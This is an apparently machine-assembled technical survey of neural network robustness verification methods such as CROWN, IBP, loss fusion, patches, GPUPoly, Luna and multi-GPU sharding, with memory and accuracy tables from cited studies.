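These ratios compare different networks, so they don't measure the time or memory the fused bound needs. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and even ordinary training of a large network on it takes a long time. Fusion removes the extra factor of 1,000 for the classes but doesn't reduce the computation due to the size of the network and dataset.

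### What loss fusion cannot do

The fused bound is a single number that does not determine the separate margins. It is enough for training, which only has to reduce the loss, but verification requires showing that every margin is positive.

The fused bound is sometimes enough to prove the classification. The correct class contributes 1 to $S$, and any other class that scores at least as high contributes at least 1 more. So if the upper bound on $S$ is below 2, which means that the loss bound is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class must have the highest score.

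This test becomes very strict when there are many classes. Suppose the bounds are exact and each of 999 rival classes trails the correct class by at least 6 for every permitted input. The classification is then safe by a wide margin. But if all the rivals trail by exactly 6 at the same input, the sum is $1+999\,e^{-6}=3.48$, which is above 2, so the test fails. If the margins are equal, each must exceed $\log 999$, or about 6.9, for the test to pass. With ten classes, the threshold is only $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

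Xu and colleagues therefore use fusion only in training. To compute verified errors on the test images, they bound each margin separately with IBP.

The $O(r)$ complexity also depends on using IBP to bound the hidden neurons. If forward mode computed those bounds instead, the total complexity would be $O((d+1)r)$, and the input dimension would dominate. Loss fusion would save almost nothing in full CROWN, because nearly all of CROWN's rows belong to hidden neurons.

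## What can a verifier avoid storing or computing?

Verification usually needs tighter intermediate bounds than IBP gives, so a verifier has to run the backward passes from hidden neurons, which CROWN-IBP omits. In a convolutional network, most coefficients in these passes are zero, and many rows have no effect on the final bound. A verifier can skip both and still get the same bounds as full CROWN.

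### Storing a patch instead of a row

A dense coefficient matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons takes 17.2 GB, although each neuron in the second layer depends on only 576 neurons in the first, which form a block of 3 by 3 positions across all 64 channels. The neuron's position in its layer determines where the block lies, so a program can store the 576 coefficients as a small dense array without listing their locations.

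auto_LiRPA has a "patches" mode that works this way. The release notes in *auto_LiRPA* (2020) date its memory-efficient GPU code for convolutional layers to October 2020.

The patch grows as the backward pass crosses more layers. Suppose it is $W$ positions wide, and the next convolution has a kernel of width $f$ and a stride of $s$, the number of positions the kernel moves between neighbouring outputs. The new width is

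$$W'=(W-1)\,s+f.$$

A pass starts from a single neuron, so $W=1$. With 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of 1, the width becomes 3, then 5, then 7, and after $t$ convolutions it is $2t+1$. If the feature maps are $H$ positions wide, a patch needs fewer coefficients than a full row by a factor of

$$\frac{H^2}{(2t+1)^2}.$$

The table applies this to layers of 64 channels at 32 by 32. The memory figures cover all 65,536 rows and one side of the bound.

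| Convolutions crossed | Patch | Coefficients per row | Memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB | 114 times |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 0.42 GB | 41 times |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 0.82 GB | 21 times |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB | 8.5 times |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 7.4 GB | 2.3 times |
| 15 | 31 × 31 | 61,504 | 16.1 GB | 1.07 times |

After 16 convolutions, the patch would be 33 positions wide, which is wider than the feature map, so a dense row would be slightly smaller than the patch.

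With strides of 2, the patch roughly doubles in width at every step back, but so does the feature map. A pass that starts at a 4 by 4 layer and crosses three such convolutions ends with a patch 15 positions wide in a 32 by 32 map. The patch covers 22% of the positions, so it still saves a factor of 4.6.

Patches also reduce the arithmetic. To bound one neuron of the second layer, a program needs 576 coefficients at the first layer and multiplies each by 27 weights to reach the three-channel input. This step takes about 1 billion multiplications for all 65,536 neurons, compared with 116 billion when every row covers the whole first layer.

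For the first few convolutions, memory and time also grow more slowly with image size. Doubling the image's height and width still quadruples the number of rows, but each row stays the same length, so both rise by a factor of 4 instead of 16. In the 224 by 224 example, the matrix between the first two layers shrinks from 41 TB to 7.4 GB.

None of this helps at a fully connected layer, so a network made up entirely of such layers gains nothing. Each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the layer before, so its row of coefficients is full after the first step back and stays full. Image classifiers usually have fully connected layers only at the end, where there are few neurons to bound. Bounding 512 such neurons takes 134 MB of coefficients when propagation reaches a layer of 65,536 neurons.

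The other limit is software support. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the settings of alpha,beta-CROWN for MATLAB users, lists "patches" as the default for convolutions and warns that it may not work with every architecture. The alternative, "matrix", supports more architectures but is slow.

### Patches on a GPU

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier built around the same idea. It runs the DeepPoly analysis, which is as tight as full CROWN. For each row, GPUPoly uses the recurrence above to find the size and position of the patch, then applies a transposed convolution that maps the old patch directly to the new one. In a residual network, where two branches of layers rejoin, it carries the row back through each branch separately and adds the coefficients where the branches began.

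Standard GPU implementations of CROWN ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly handled a 34-layer residual network with 967,000 neurons on a Tesla V100 with 16 GB. GPUPoly did so even though it stores an interval for each coefficient, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic. It always rounds these intervals outward because floating-point rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof. Luna and most other current verifiers don't keep these intervals, so their proofs hold only up to rounding error.

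General-purpose sparse formats are a poor substitute for patches because they store an index with every coefficient. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a format that divides the matrix into one block per network layer and stores each block in its most compact form: dense for a fully connected layer, diagonal for a ReLU and kernel-shaped for a convolution. A convolution has the same weights at every position, so a verifier can store them once for all rows. The rows stop sharing coefficients at the next ReLU layer because its slopes differ by position, but the coefficients outside the patch are still zero.

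Choosing a layout also takes time. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes programs in which the CPU selects the layout and the matching GPU operation during the calculation. The GPU sits idle during this selection, and the CPU repeats it every time an operation runs, even though the shapes of the layers never change.

### Leaving out stable neurons

A verifier bounds a hidden neuron only to choose the two lines around its ReLU. If IBP has already shown that the neuron's input $z$ never changes sign, both lines are 0 or both are $z$. Narrowing the interval with a backward pass would not change these lines, so the verifier can leave that neuron's row out of the pass.

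Neuron 4 in the worked example is such a case, since lowering its upper limit from 32 to 24.3 did not change the result. LeCates and Wu justify the shortcut by arguing that IBP's limits for a stable neuron are already as tight as CROWN's. Neuron 4 is a counterexample, but the shortcut is still harmless because later backward passes use only the neuron's lines, not its limits.

GPUPoly applies it as follows.

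1. Run IBP through the whole network.
2. At each ReLU layer, copy the rows of the unstable neurons into a smaller matrix.
3. Carry this matrix back towards the input. Concretize it at intervals along the way, and remove the rows of neurons that turn out to be stable.
4. Run IBP again from this layer onward with the new limits, so that fewer neurons in later layers look unstable.

If one neuron in ten is unstable, the matrix has a tenth as many rows, and memory and time fall by a factor of ten. This saving multiplies with the saving from patches. If every neuron is unstable, GPUPoly does the same computation as the original method, plus a negligible amount of checking.

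The number of unstable neurons depends mostly on how the network was trained. The table gives some of Müller and colleagues' results. DiffAI is a form of certified training, while PGD training uses attacked images without proving robustness. Each fraction is the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust.

| Network | Neurons | Training | $\epsilon$ | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly | GPUPoly, median time |
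|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 0 of 9,901 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 1,672 of 4,615 | 2,838 of 4,615 | 4.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 0 of 823 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 138 of 372 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 126 of 356 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

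The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but GPUPoly took about 23,000 times as long on the PGD-trained one, even though the perturbations for that network were 16 times smaller. Certified training had made most of the other network's neurons stable, so GPUPoly had few rows left to propagate backward. The network with certified training was also much less accurate, classifying 372 of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the PGD-trained network.

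The median runtime of 34.5 milliseconds for nearly a million neurons is therefore little evidence of how fast GPUPoly would be on networks trained in the ordinary way. On networks with certified training, a few images took orders of magnitude longer than the median because GPUPoly could not drop their rows early.

On three networks with ordinary training, GPUPoly's median time was 900 to 1,900 times shorter than that of the older CPU version of DeepPoly. Two of the three are fully connected and have no patches, and the convolutional one gained no more than they did. The CPU version already skips zeros by storing an index with each coefficient, so the speedup on these networks probably comes mostly from the GPU. On three networks trained with DiffAI, the factor was 22,000 to 68,000. GPUPoly drops the rows of stable neurons while the CPU version carries back every row, which probably explains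 most of the difference between the two groups.

### When Luna skips a whole pass

Luna, the C++ program by LeCates and Wu, also starts with IBP. For each layer that feeds a nonlinear function, it then applies three tests to decide whether a backward pass is necessary:

1. Every operation before the layer is of a type for which Luna accepts interval bounds, such as an affine map.
2. The layer is linear and takes its input only from the network's input.
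3. None of the layer's neurons is unstable.

If any test succeeds, Luna keeps the IBP bounds for the layer. Otherwise, it runs a backward pass with rows only for the unstable neurons.

The first test can affect the final bound, but the second and third don't. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, one affine layer computes $h_1=h_2=x$, and the next computes $h_1-h_2$ with no ReLU in between. The result is always 0, but IBP gives $[-2,2]$. These limits are valid but not exact, as LeCates and Wu assume. In practice, the second affine map is often a batch normalization after a convolution. IBP loses nothing there because each output of the normalization depends on a single input.

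auto_LiRPA lets the user supply earlier bounds for similar purposes. One argument of its main function only tells the program which ReLU neurons are stable, and the program recomputes the bounds of the others. A second argument fixes the bounds of whole layers, so that no pass from those layers is necessary. A complete verifier can use either one after it splits a problem, because bounds that hold for the whole set of inputs also hold for every piece of it. Fixing whole layers saves more time, but the intermediate bounds then don't tighten as the pieces get smaller.

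### Computing the rows in chunks

If the remaining rows still don't fit in memory, the verifier can propagate them backward in chunks, which lowers the peak memory but not the total arithmetic. GPUPoly does this whenever its matrix is too large for the GPU's memory. Very small chunks are slower because they leave part of the GPU unused.

The MathWorks documentation lists this setting for alpha,beta-CROWN as the batch size in "batched CROWN". Its default is $10^9$, so large that the verifier normally splits nothing. A user who runs out of memory has to lower it by hand. *Bound Options*, the list of public settings for the underlying library, auto_LiRPA, has no equivalent.

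A separate setting limits how many rival classes alpha-CROWN handles at once. The default is 32, so a problem with 200 classes and 199 margins takes seven batches. Before tuning slopes, the verifier can also drop rivals that plain CROWN has already ruled out. This option is off by default, but it can save a lot of work because alpha-CROWN's default settings let it repeat its calculation up to 100 times. Dropping these rivals doesn't change the verdict, since their margins are already proved positive.

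Chunking saves less memory when the verifier needs gradients. Luna tunes the slopes of all its backward passes together, so it must differentiate through the passes from hidden layers as well as the one from the output. As in training, automatic differentiation needs the earlier matrices again, and the tuned slopes also take up memory.

### Luna against auto_LiRPA

The CIFAR-100 comparison was one of 11 that LeCates and Wu ran on problem sets from the 2025 verification competition. Both programs ran alpha-CROWN with 20 tuning steps. A problem counts as finished if the program returned bounds within 300 seconds, even if those bounds were too loose to decide the property.

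Without a GPU, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Most of the gap comes from the CIFAR-100 networks. On an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, both programs finished every problem. The table lists Luna's figure first.

| Benchmark | Problems | Finished on CPU | Average time on CPU | Average time on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 170 / 100 | 44.9 / 136.6 s | 13.3 / 25.4 s |
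| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 32 / 20 | 18.6 / 45.0 s | 14.5 / 21.2 s |
| Metaroom | 100 | 100 / 95 | 1.7 / 5.3 s | 3.1 / 9.1 s |
| SAT ReLU | 98 | 98 / 98 | 0.5 / 5.1 s | 2.7 / 8.9 s |

The averages include only problems that both programs finished, so the CPU averages leave out the larger CIFAR-100 networks, on which auto_LiRPA always timed out.

Much of the difference on small networks is startup time. Luna takes about half a second to start, while auto_LiRPA takes 4.8 seconds because it loads Python and PyTorch. The SAT ReLU networks are tiny, so their A100 times are probably almost all startup. Subtracting these times from the CIFAR-100 times leaves about 11 seconds for Luna and 16 for auto_LiRPA, which reduces the ratio between them from 1.9 to 1.5. On CPU, the same correction hardly changes the factor of three.

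We can't tell from the experiment how much the three tests contribute to the gap. Both programs switched automatically between full matrices and patches, so patches are unlikely to explain it. The bounds were nearly the same. On CPU, Luna's were tighter on average for five of the 11 benchmarks, equal for four and slightly looser for two.

### Early stops and sampled bounds

A verifier can also end a backward pass before it reaches the input. It then concretizes at a hidden layer, using that layer's intermediate bounds in place of the limits on the input. The resulting bound is valid if the intermediate bounds are, but it may be looser because separate intervals don't capture how that layer's neurons vary together.

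Stopping a pass early can loosen the bound a lot or not at all. In the worked example, the pass for the upper bound reaches $y\le 2a_1+a_2$ at the first hidden layer. With $a_1\le 7$ and $a_2\le 18$, stopping there gives an upper bound of 32, whereas continuing to the input gives 24.3. The pass for the lower bound reaches $y\ge-1.5a_1+2.75a_2-31.5$ at the same layer, and stopping there gives $-42$, the same as the full pass.

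GPUPoly's early stopping is sound. It uses proven intervals to compute bounds partway through the backward pass, and it ends a row's pass only if those bounds show that the neuron is stable. Relaxed-CROWN, from *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, is also sound, because the linear functions it inserts after $v$ layers are proven bounds.

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) deliberately give up this guarantee in *BaB-ND*. Their program plans robot movements with a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. It splits the set of possible sequences into pieces, estimates a lower bound on the cost in each piece, and discards every piece whose bound is above the best cost found so far.

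Planning 20 steps ahead means applying the network 20 times in a row. In a computation this deep, CROWN's bounds become too loose to rule anything out, and the time to compute the intermediate bounds grows with the square of the number of layers. BaB-ND therefore stops the backward pass early. It also gets the intermediate bounds from samples, by running the network on many action sequences from the piece and recording the smallest and largest input each neuron receives.

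Such a range can be too narrow because the samples may miss the extremes. The bounding lines may then be invalid, as with random projections.

The worked example shows how large the error can be. Take the four inputs $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(1,2)$ as samples. Across them, $z_3$ ranges from $-22$ to 8, $a_1$ from 0 to 4 and $a_2$ from 0 to 11. Relaxing neuron 3 over its sampled range gives

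$$-0.13\,a_1+2.07\,a_2-11.73,$$

and stopping at the first hidden layer gives an estimated lower bound of $-12.3$. The true minimum is $-33$. A planner that had already found a value of $-20$ elsewhere would discard this piece, although it contains a much better solution.

The samples cause this error, not the early stop. With proven intervals, stopping at the same point gave $-42$, which is a valid bound. Continuing the pass back to the input would not fix a relaxation built from too narrow a range.

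Shen and colleagues accept the risk because a planner needs good actions but doesn't need proof that no better ones exist. In their tests, BaB-ND handled networks with more than 500,000 parameters over 20 steps. Mixed-integer programming, an exact method, found no solution within 300 seconds in 27 of 36 simpler settings. A verifier cannot accept the same risk, because a single interval that is too narrow can lead it to claim it has proved something false.

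## How much do more GPUs help, and what fills their memory?

A second GPU doubles the memory available to a verifier, but this helps a bounding pass only if the program splits the data that filled the first GPU across both. In plain CROWN, coefficient matrices take up most of the memory. alpha-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lines that bound ReLUs from below, also stores those slopes and everything needed to compute their gradients.

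### A slope for every neuron and every bound

CROWN picks the slope of an unstable neuron's lower line by a fixed rule, so a program can recompute it when needed. alpha-CROWN starts from the same slopes and improves them in steps. Each step runs the backward passes, computes how the final bound changes with each slope, and adjusts the slopes slightly, keeping them between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. A program can discard its coefficient matrices after each step, but it has to keep the slopes until the last step.

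The tightest bounds require more than one slope per neuron, because the best slope depends on which quantity is being bounded. In the small network bounded by hand earlier, neuron 2 contributes to both the upper limit of $z_3$ and the lower limit of the output $y$. Its best slope for bounding $z_3$ is 0.29, which reduces the upper limit from 28 to 24.5. That lowers the upper line of neuron 3, and neuron 2's best slope for bounding $y$ is then 0.07.

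| Slope of neuron 2's lower line | Lower limit of $y$ |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | −42 |
| Tuned for $y$ only | −40.7 |
| One tuned slope for both bounds | −39.7 |
| A separate tuned slope for each bound | −36.8 |
| Exact minimum | −33 |

Giving every hidden neuron's bounds their own slopes requires a great deal of memory. A neuron in layer $k$ needs a slope for each unstable neuron in all the layers below it, once for its lower bound and once for its upper bound. Between layers of $n_k$ and $n_v$ neurons, that makes up to $n_kn_v$ slopes per side, as many as a dense coefficient matrix has entries. For the two convolutional layers of 65,536 neurons, the slopes would take another 17.2 GB per side. (Only slopes inside a neuron's patch affect its bound, so a program that stored no others would need 0.15 GB.)

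The peak memory for coefficient matrices depends only on the largest matrix, but the memory for slopes also grows with depth, because the slopes for every pair of layers have to be stored at the same time. Wang and colleagues count $O(m^2n^2)$ slopes for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons. Ten layers of 1,000 neurons have 90 million slopes, which take 360 MB per image.

Wang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which is also the default in auto_LiRPA. Adam keeps two running averages for each slope. With the slope itself and its gradient, that makes four numbers per slope, so the 360 MB becomes 1.4 GB. The coefficient matrices kept for the gradients take another 360 MB, as they do in training.

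### Sharing slopes

Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so several bounds can share one slope and still be valid, though looser. Wang and colleagues thought that using separate slopes for every hidden neuron would create too many to optimise efficiently, so they let all the neurons in a layer share one set when bounding that layer. An earlier method used the same slopes for every bound in the network. The table shows the effect of these choices for the ten layers of 1,000 neurons.

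| Which bounds share slopes | Growth | Number of slopes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $m^2n^2$ | 90 million | 360 MB |
| Those of neurons in the same layer | $m^2n$ | 90,000 | 0.36 MB |
| All | $mn$ | 9,000 | 0.04 MB |

Sharing within a layer removes the product of two widths from the memory requirement. auto_LiRPA offers this as an option for very large models, and its documentation describes the loss of tightness as slight. MathWorks lists a similar option for alpha,beta-CROWN. Both options are off by default.

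auto_LiRPA saves memory in another way by default: it tunes only the bounds of the last layer and leaves the intermediate bounds fixed. The number of slopes is then the number of hidden neurons times the number of margins. For nine margins and the two layers of 65,536 neurons, that is 4.7 MB per side. The price is that tuning can no longer tighten the intermediate bounds, which gave most of the improvement in the small example.

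Stable neurons need no slopes. Luna, by LeCates and Wu, creates slopes only for neurons that interval bounds don't show to be stable, and only when a backward pass first reaches their layer. If one neuron in ten is unstable, storing separate slopes for each hidden neuron's bounds takes about a hundredth of the memory, because there are a tenth as many neurons to bound and a tenth as many that need slopes.

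Luna tunes the intermediate slopes, but only to tighten the output bounds. A step can therefore loosen an intermediate bound, which may make more neurons unstable. Luna prevents this by storing the best bounds found so far for each neuron and using them whenever a new step produces looser ones.

### One set of slopes per subproblem

Branch and bound splits a hard case into subproblems that the verifier bounds separately. A split usually assumes that the input to one unstable ReLU is negative in one subproblem and positive in the other, which makes the neuron stable in both. The best slopes differ between subproblems, so each subproblem has its own set, plus one tuned number for every neuron split so far.

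Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute all the intermediate bounds after every split, so they compute these bounds once at the start and then update only the limits of the split neurons. Each subproblem then needs slopes only for the pass that starts at the output.

This makes a subproblem small, but verifiers process as many as they can at once. On a GPU with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues selected 4,096 subproblems at a time for a small convolutional network and only eight for a residual network. MathWorks lists 64 as the default for alpha,beta-CROWN. Lowering this number saves memory, but the search then makes less use of the GPU.

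### Splitting the weights and the coefficients

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (June 2026), Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to auto_LiRPA and alpha,beta-CROWN. They tested them on two A40 GPUs with 48 GB each.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a layer. Suppose two GPUs share a network with one hidden layer. Each GPU takes half of the hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a backward pass, each GPU holds the coefficients of its own neurons and propagates them back to the input. The two results are partial sums, so the GPUs exchange them once and add them. This splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs.

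The test network had 4,096 input dimensions, 262,144 hidden neurons and one output. On a batch of 2,048 inputs, CROWN's peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two, a factor of 1.985. Splitting only the weights would have saved far less, because they account for only about 4 GB of the original peak. The rest is equivalent to ten or eleven arrays of 2.1 GB, each holding one number per hidden neuron for each input in the batch.

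This network is an easy case because interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for its only hidden layer. In a deeper network, CROWN needs backward passes to bound the neurons inside the split parts, and the GPUs would have to exchange data at each step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used IBP for those neurons instead. They compared the resulting bounds with those from a single GPU, using handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer.

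| Network | Split parts | Largest change in lower bounds | Largest change in upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 layers | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds remain valid, but a lower bound that has dropped by several hundred is very unlikely to prove a margin positive. The intervals cause this loss of tightness, not the use of two GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that carefully timed exchanges could recover most of it, but they did not build a version that does this.

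They also ruled out giving each GPU a consecutive group of layers. Every backward pass goes through all the layers below its starting point, so they expected transferring weight matrices between GPUs to cancel the benefit. Sending the coefficient matrix instead might not be better, because for a hidden layer it can be as large as the weight matrix.

### Splitting only the stored weights

Fully sharded data parallelism divides the storage between GPUs but not the arithmetic. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs send each other the missing halves, and they delete the assembled matrix afterwards. Implementing this took about 100 lines of code, compared with 500 for tensor parallelism.

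Each GPU performs the same operations as a single GPU would, so the bounds matched those from a single GPU to the last bit in all eight tests. The two GPUs duplicate each other's work, so there is no reason to expect this method to make a bounding pass faster. The experiments measured memory, not running time.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simple model of the memory. Take $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each. The weights take $mn^2$ numbers, and if $C$ coefficient matrices are in memory at once, they take another $Cn^2$. With $P$ GPUs, the peak on each is

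| Method | Peak per GPU |
|---|---|
| One GPU | $(m+C)\,n^2$ |
| Tensor parallelism | $(m+C)\,n^2/P$ |
| Fully sharded weights | $(m/P+1+C)\,n^2$ |

The 1 in the last row stands for the weight matrix the GPUs have assembled for the current layer. The number of coefficient matrices, $C$, isn't divided by the number of GPUs, $P$, so extra GPUs soon save little memory. With eight layers and four coefficient matrices, the peak is $12n^2$ on one GPU, $9n^2$ on each of two and $6n^2$ on each of eight, and it can't fall below $5n^2$ however many GPUs are used.

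For four layers and two GPUs, the model predicts a saving of 20% with one coefficient matrix in memory and 12.5% with four. The measured savings were larger. In the table, the baseline is the memory in use before bounding begins.

| Network | Baseline, one GPU | Baseline, sharded | Peak, one GPU | Peak, sharded | Peak saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 2.27 GB | 0.42 GB | 3.80 GB | 2.53 GB | 34% |
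| 4 layers of 8,192 | 8.76 GB | 1.59 GB | 14.76 GB | 9.78 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 9.72 GB | 0.93 GB | 16.73 GB | 10.23 GB | 39% |

At widths of 1,024 and below, the peak savings were negligible.

### Why did the baseline fall by more than half?

The baselines in the table fell by 82 to 90%, although storing half of the weights on each of two GPUs should only halve them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that auto_LiRPA allocates extra buffers while building its computational graph, and that the sharded version avoids them by delaying the allocation of full-size arrays.

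The weights of the network with four layers of 4,096 neurons take only 0.2 to 0.3 GB, about a tenth of its baseline. Storing half of them elsewhere can save at most 0.15 GB, but the baseline fell by 1.86 GB and the peak by 1.27 GB, so most of the saving must come from the missing buffers. A program on a single GPU could perhaps save much of the same memory by not allocating those buffers, so the 34 to 39% is poor evidence for the value of a second GPU.

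It isn't clear what the buffers contain. Going from four layers to eight slightly more than doubled the weights but multiplied the single-GPU baseline by 4.3, which is roughly what we would expect if memory grew with the square of the depth. The buffers might therefore hold coefficient matrices left over from backward passes between every pair of layers, but this is a guess.

### Two GPUs in branch and bound

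Fully sharded weights also work with branch and bound. To compare the sharded version with a single-GPU version, Vorobyov and Ilyushin made both do the same work for ten rounds on the six-layer digit classifier. In an early comparison, the single-GPU program had automatically enlarged its batches and so processed a different set of subproblems, which made the apparent 27-fold advantage over one GPU unreliable.

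| Subproblems selected per round | Peak, one GPU | Peak, each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

The second GPU saved no memory, and exchanging weights added 4 MB. The network's weights take about 1.5 MB, while Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the memory for slopes at about 1.5 GB. They conclude that slopes are the bottleneck in branch and bound.

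But the 1.5 GB is nearly all of the peak memory, so it probably includes more than the slopes. Each additional subproblem in the batch added about 370 kB. The network has at most 1,536 hidden neurons, so one slope for each takes 6 kB. Separate slopes for several margins, Adam's running averages and the matrices kept for gradients could make up the difference, but the paper gives no breakdown. The measurements show that memory grows with the number of subproblems and hardly depends on the weights.

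Convolutional networks gave the same result. On a medium-sized residual network for CIFAR-100, peak memory fell by 3%, from 960 to 930 MB, and on a larger one it rose from 4,611 to 4,642 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that the larger network has 95 MB of weights and over 4 GB of slopes. The estimate for the weights looks high, since Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for the CIFAR-100 networks in the competition, which would take 10 to 15 MB. alpha-CROWN proved the property on the larger network before any splitting, so this case doesn't test branch and bound.

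Dividing the slopes among the GPUs would be more useful, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin name it as the next step. The simplest way is to give each GPU different subproblems. Subproblems are independent, so two GPUs could process twice as many at once and would need to exchange little beyond the list of unsolved ones. Each GPU would need its own copy of the weights, which hardly matters when they take 1.5 MB. If a single subproblem is too large for one GPU, each GPU could bound different hidden neurons and exchange only the resulting limits, because the rows of the coefficient matrix are also independent.

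Neither arrangement changes how the memory grows. Even if the memory were split perfectly across GPUs, doubling the width of every layer would take four times as many GPUs.

All of these measurements used two GPUs, and no later verifier appears to have used more. Developers had little reason to try more for the 2026 competition, because its machines had at most one GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory. None of the thirteen tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues published mentions dividing work among several GPUs.

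## Do linear bounds train better networks than intervals?

When the permitted perturbation is small, training on linear bounds can give much lower verified errors than training the same architecture with interval bound propagation (IBP). When it is large, linear bounds help early in training but usually do worse than IBP if used until the end. The leading methods of 2026 train with IBP and use linear bounds only to verify the finished network.

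### Verified errors with loss fusion

Xu and colleagues trained four architectures with the same settings, once with IBP and once with CROWN-IBP plus loss fusion. The table gives the verified errors, at $\epsilon=8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and $1/255$ for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10, IBP | CIFAR-10, fused | Tiny-ImageNet, IBP | Tiny-ImageNet, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 69.56% | 66.62% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
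| DenseNet | 69.59% | 67.57% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 70.04% | 67.77% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 70.41% | 68.25% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

Linear bounds lowered the verified error in all eight cases, by 2 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. The networks also made fewer mistakes on unperturbed images, with the seven-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 falling from 57.95% to 53.71%. The paper doesn't show how much these results vary between runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all eight are.

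Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gain without fusion. On DM-large, the best verified error at $8/255$ was 70.81% with IBP and 66.94% with CROWN-IBP.

However, these networks were trained largely with IBP. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 200 epochs of ordinary training, then 800 in which $\epsilon$ rose and the weight on the linear bounds fell from 1 to 0, then 1,100 of pure IBP. (They give the total as 2,000 epochs, but the phases add up to 2,100.) More than half of all epochs used no linear bounds. The researchers also computed every verified error in the table with IBP. The experiment therefore shows that linear bounds are a good way to start IBP training, but it doesn't test training on linear bounds alone.

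In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues trained film-review classifiers to withstand the replacement of one word by a synonym. For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the verified error was 21.8% with IBP, 21.0% with the gradual switch to IBP and 22.7% with linear bounds kept to the end. For a Transformer, the three errors were within half a percentage point of one another.

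Linear bounds also make the early phase of training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained 17 small and medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks with schedules of different lengths. When $\epsilon$ rose quickly and the loss had no term for ordinary accuracy, IBP failed to converge on some of the networks, while CROWN-IBP gave consistently better results.

A different activation function can recover much of the same gain. Lyu and colleagues replaced ReLU with ParamRamp, which also levels off for large inputs, at a height the network learns. On DM-large at $8/255$, IBP training with ParamRamp reached a verified error of 67.26%, close to the 66.94% of CROWN-IBP with ReLU. CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp reached 65.19%, so linear bounds still lowered the error by about two points. On MNIST, ParamRamp made an epoch of IBP training only 9% longer.

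### CROWN on networks trained with IBP

Full CROWN normally gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but it gave a far higher verified error on the four-layer MNIST network described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues had trained with IBP. They found the same at other perturbation sizes and on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and $\epsilon$ | Verified with IBP | Verified with CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
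| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% |

Lyu and colleagues traced this to the lower line of unstable neurons in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. CROWN's least-area rule often gives that line a slope of 1, so it falls to the negative number $l$ at the left end of the interval, while IBP's lower line stays at 0. IBP training adjusts the weights to make the bounds tight with flat lines, so using a steeper line can make them much looser.

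Giving every unstable neuron a lower line of slope 0 fixes this. Lyu and colleagues proved that full CROWN is then never looser than CROWN-IBP, which is never looser than IBP.

The remedy was tested on a DM-large network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. IBP gave a verified error of 70.10%, while CROWN-IBP gave 85.66% with the least-area rule and 70.01% with slope 0. Full CROWN needed too much memory to run, but the theorem covers it too.

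The improvement was only 0.09 points, even though the method is normally much tighter, because IBP training had made most of the neurons inactive and both methods treat an inactive neuron as exactly 0. In a network with ordinary training, Lyu and colleagues found more than 95% of neurons unstable. The least-area rule usually gives tighter bounds there than slope 0.

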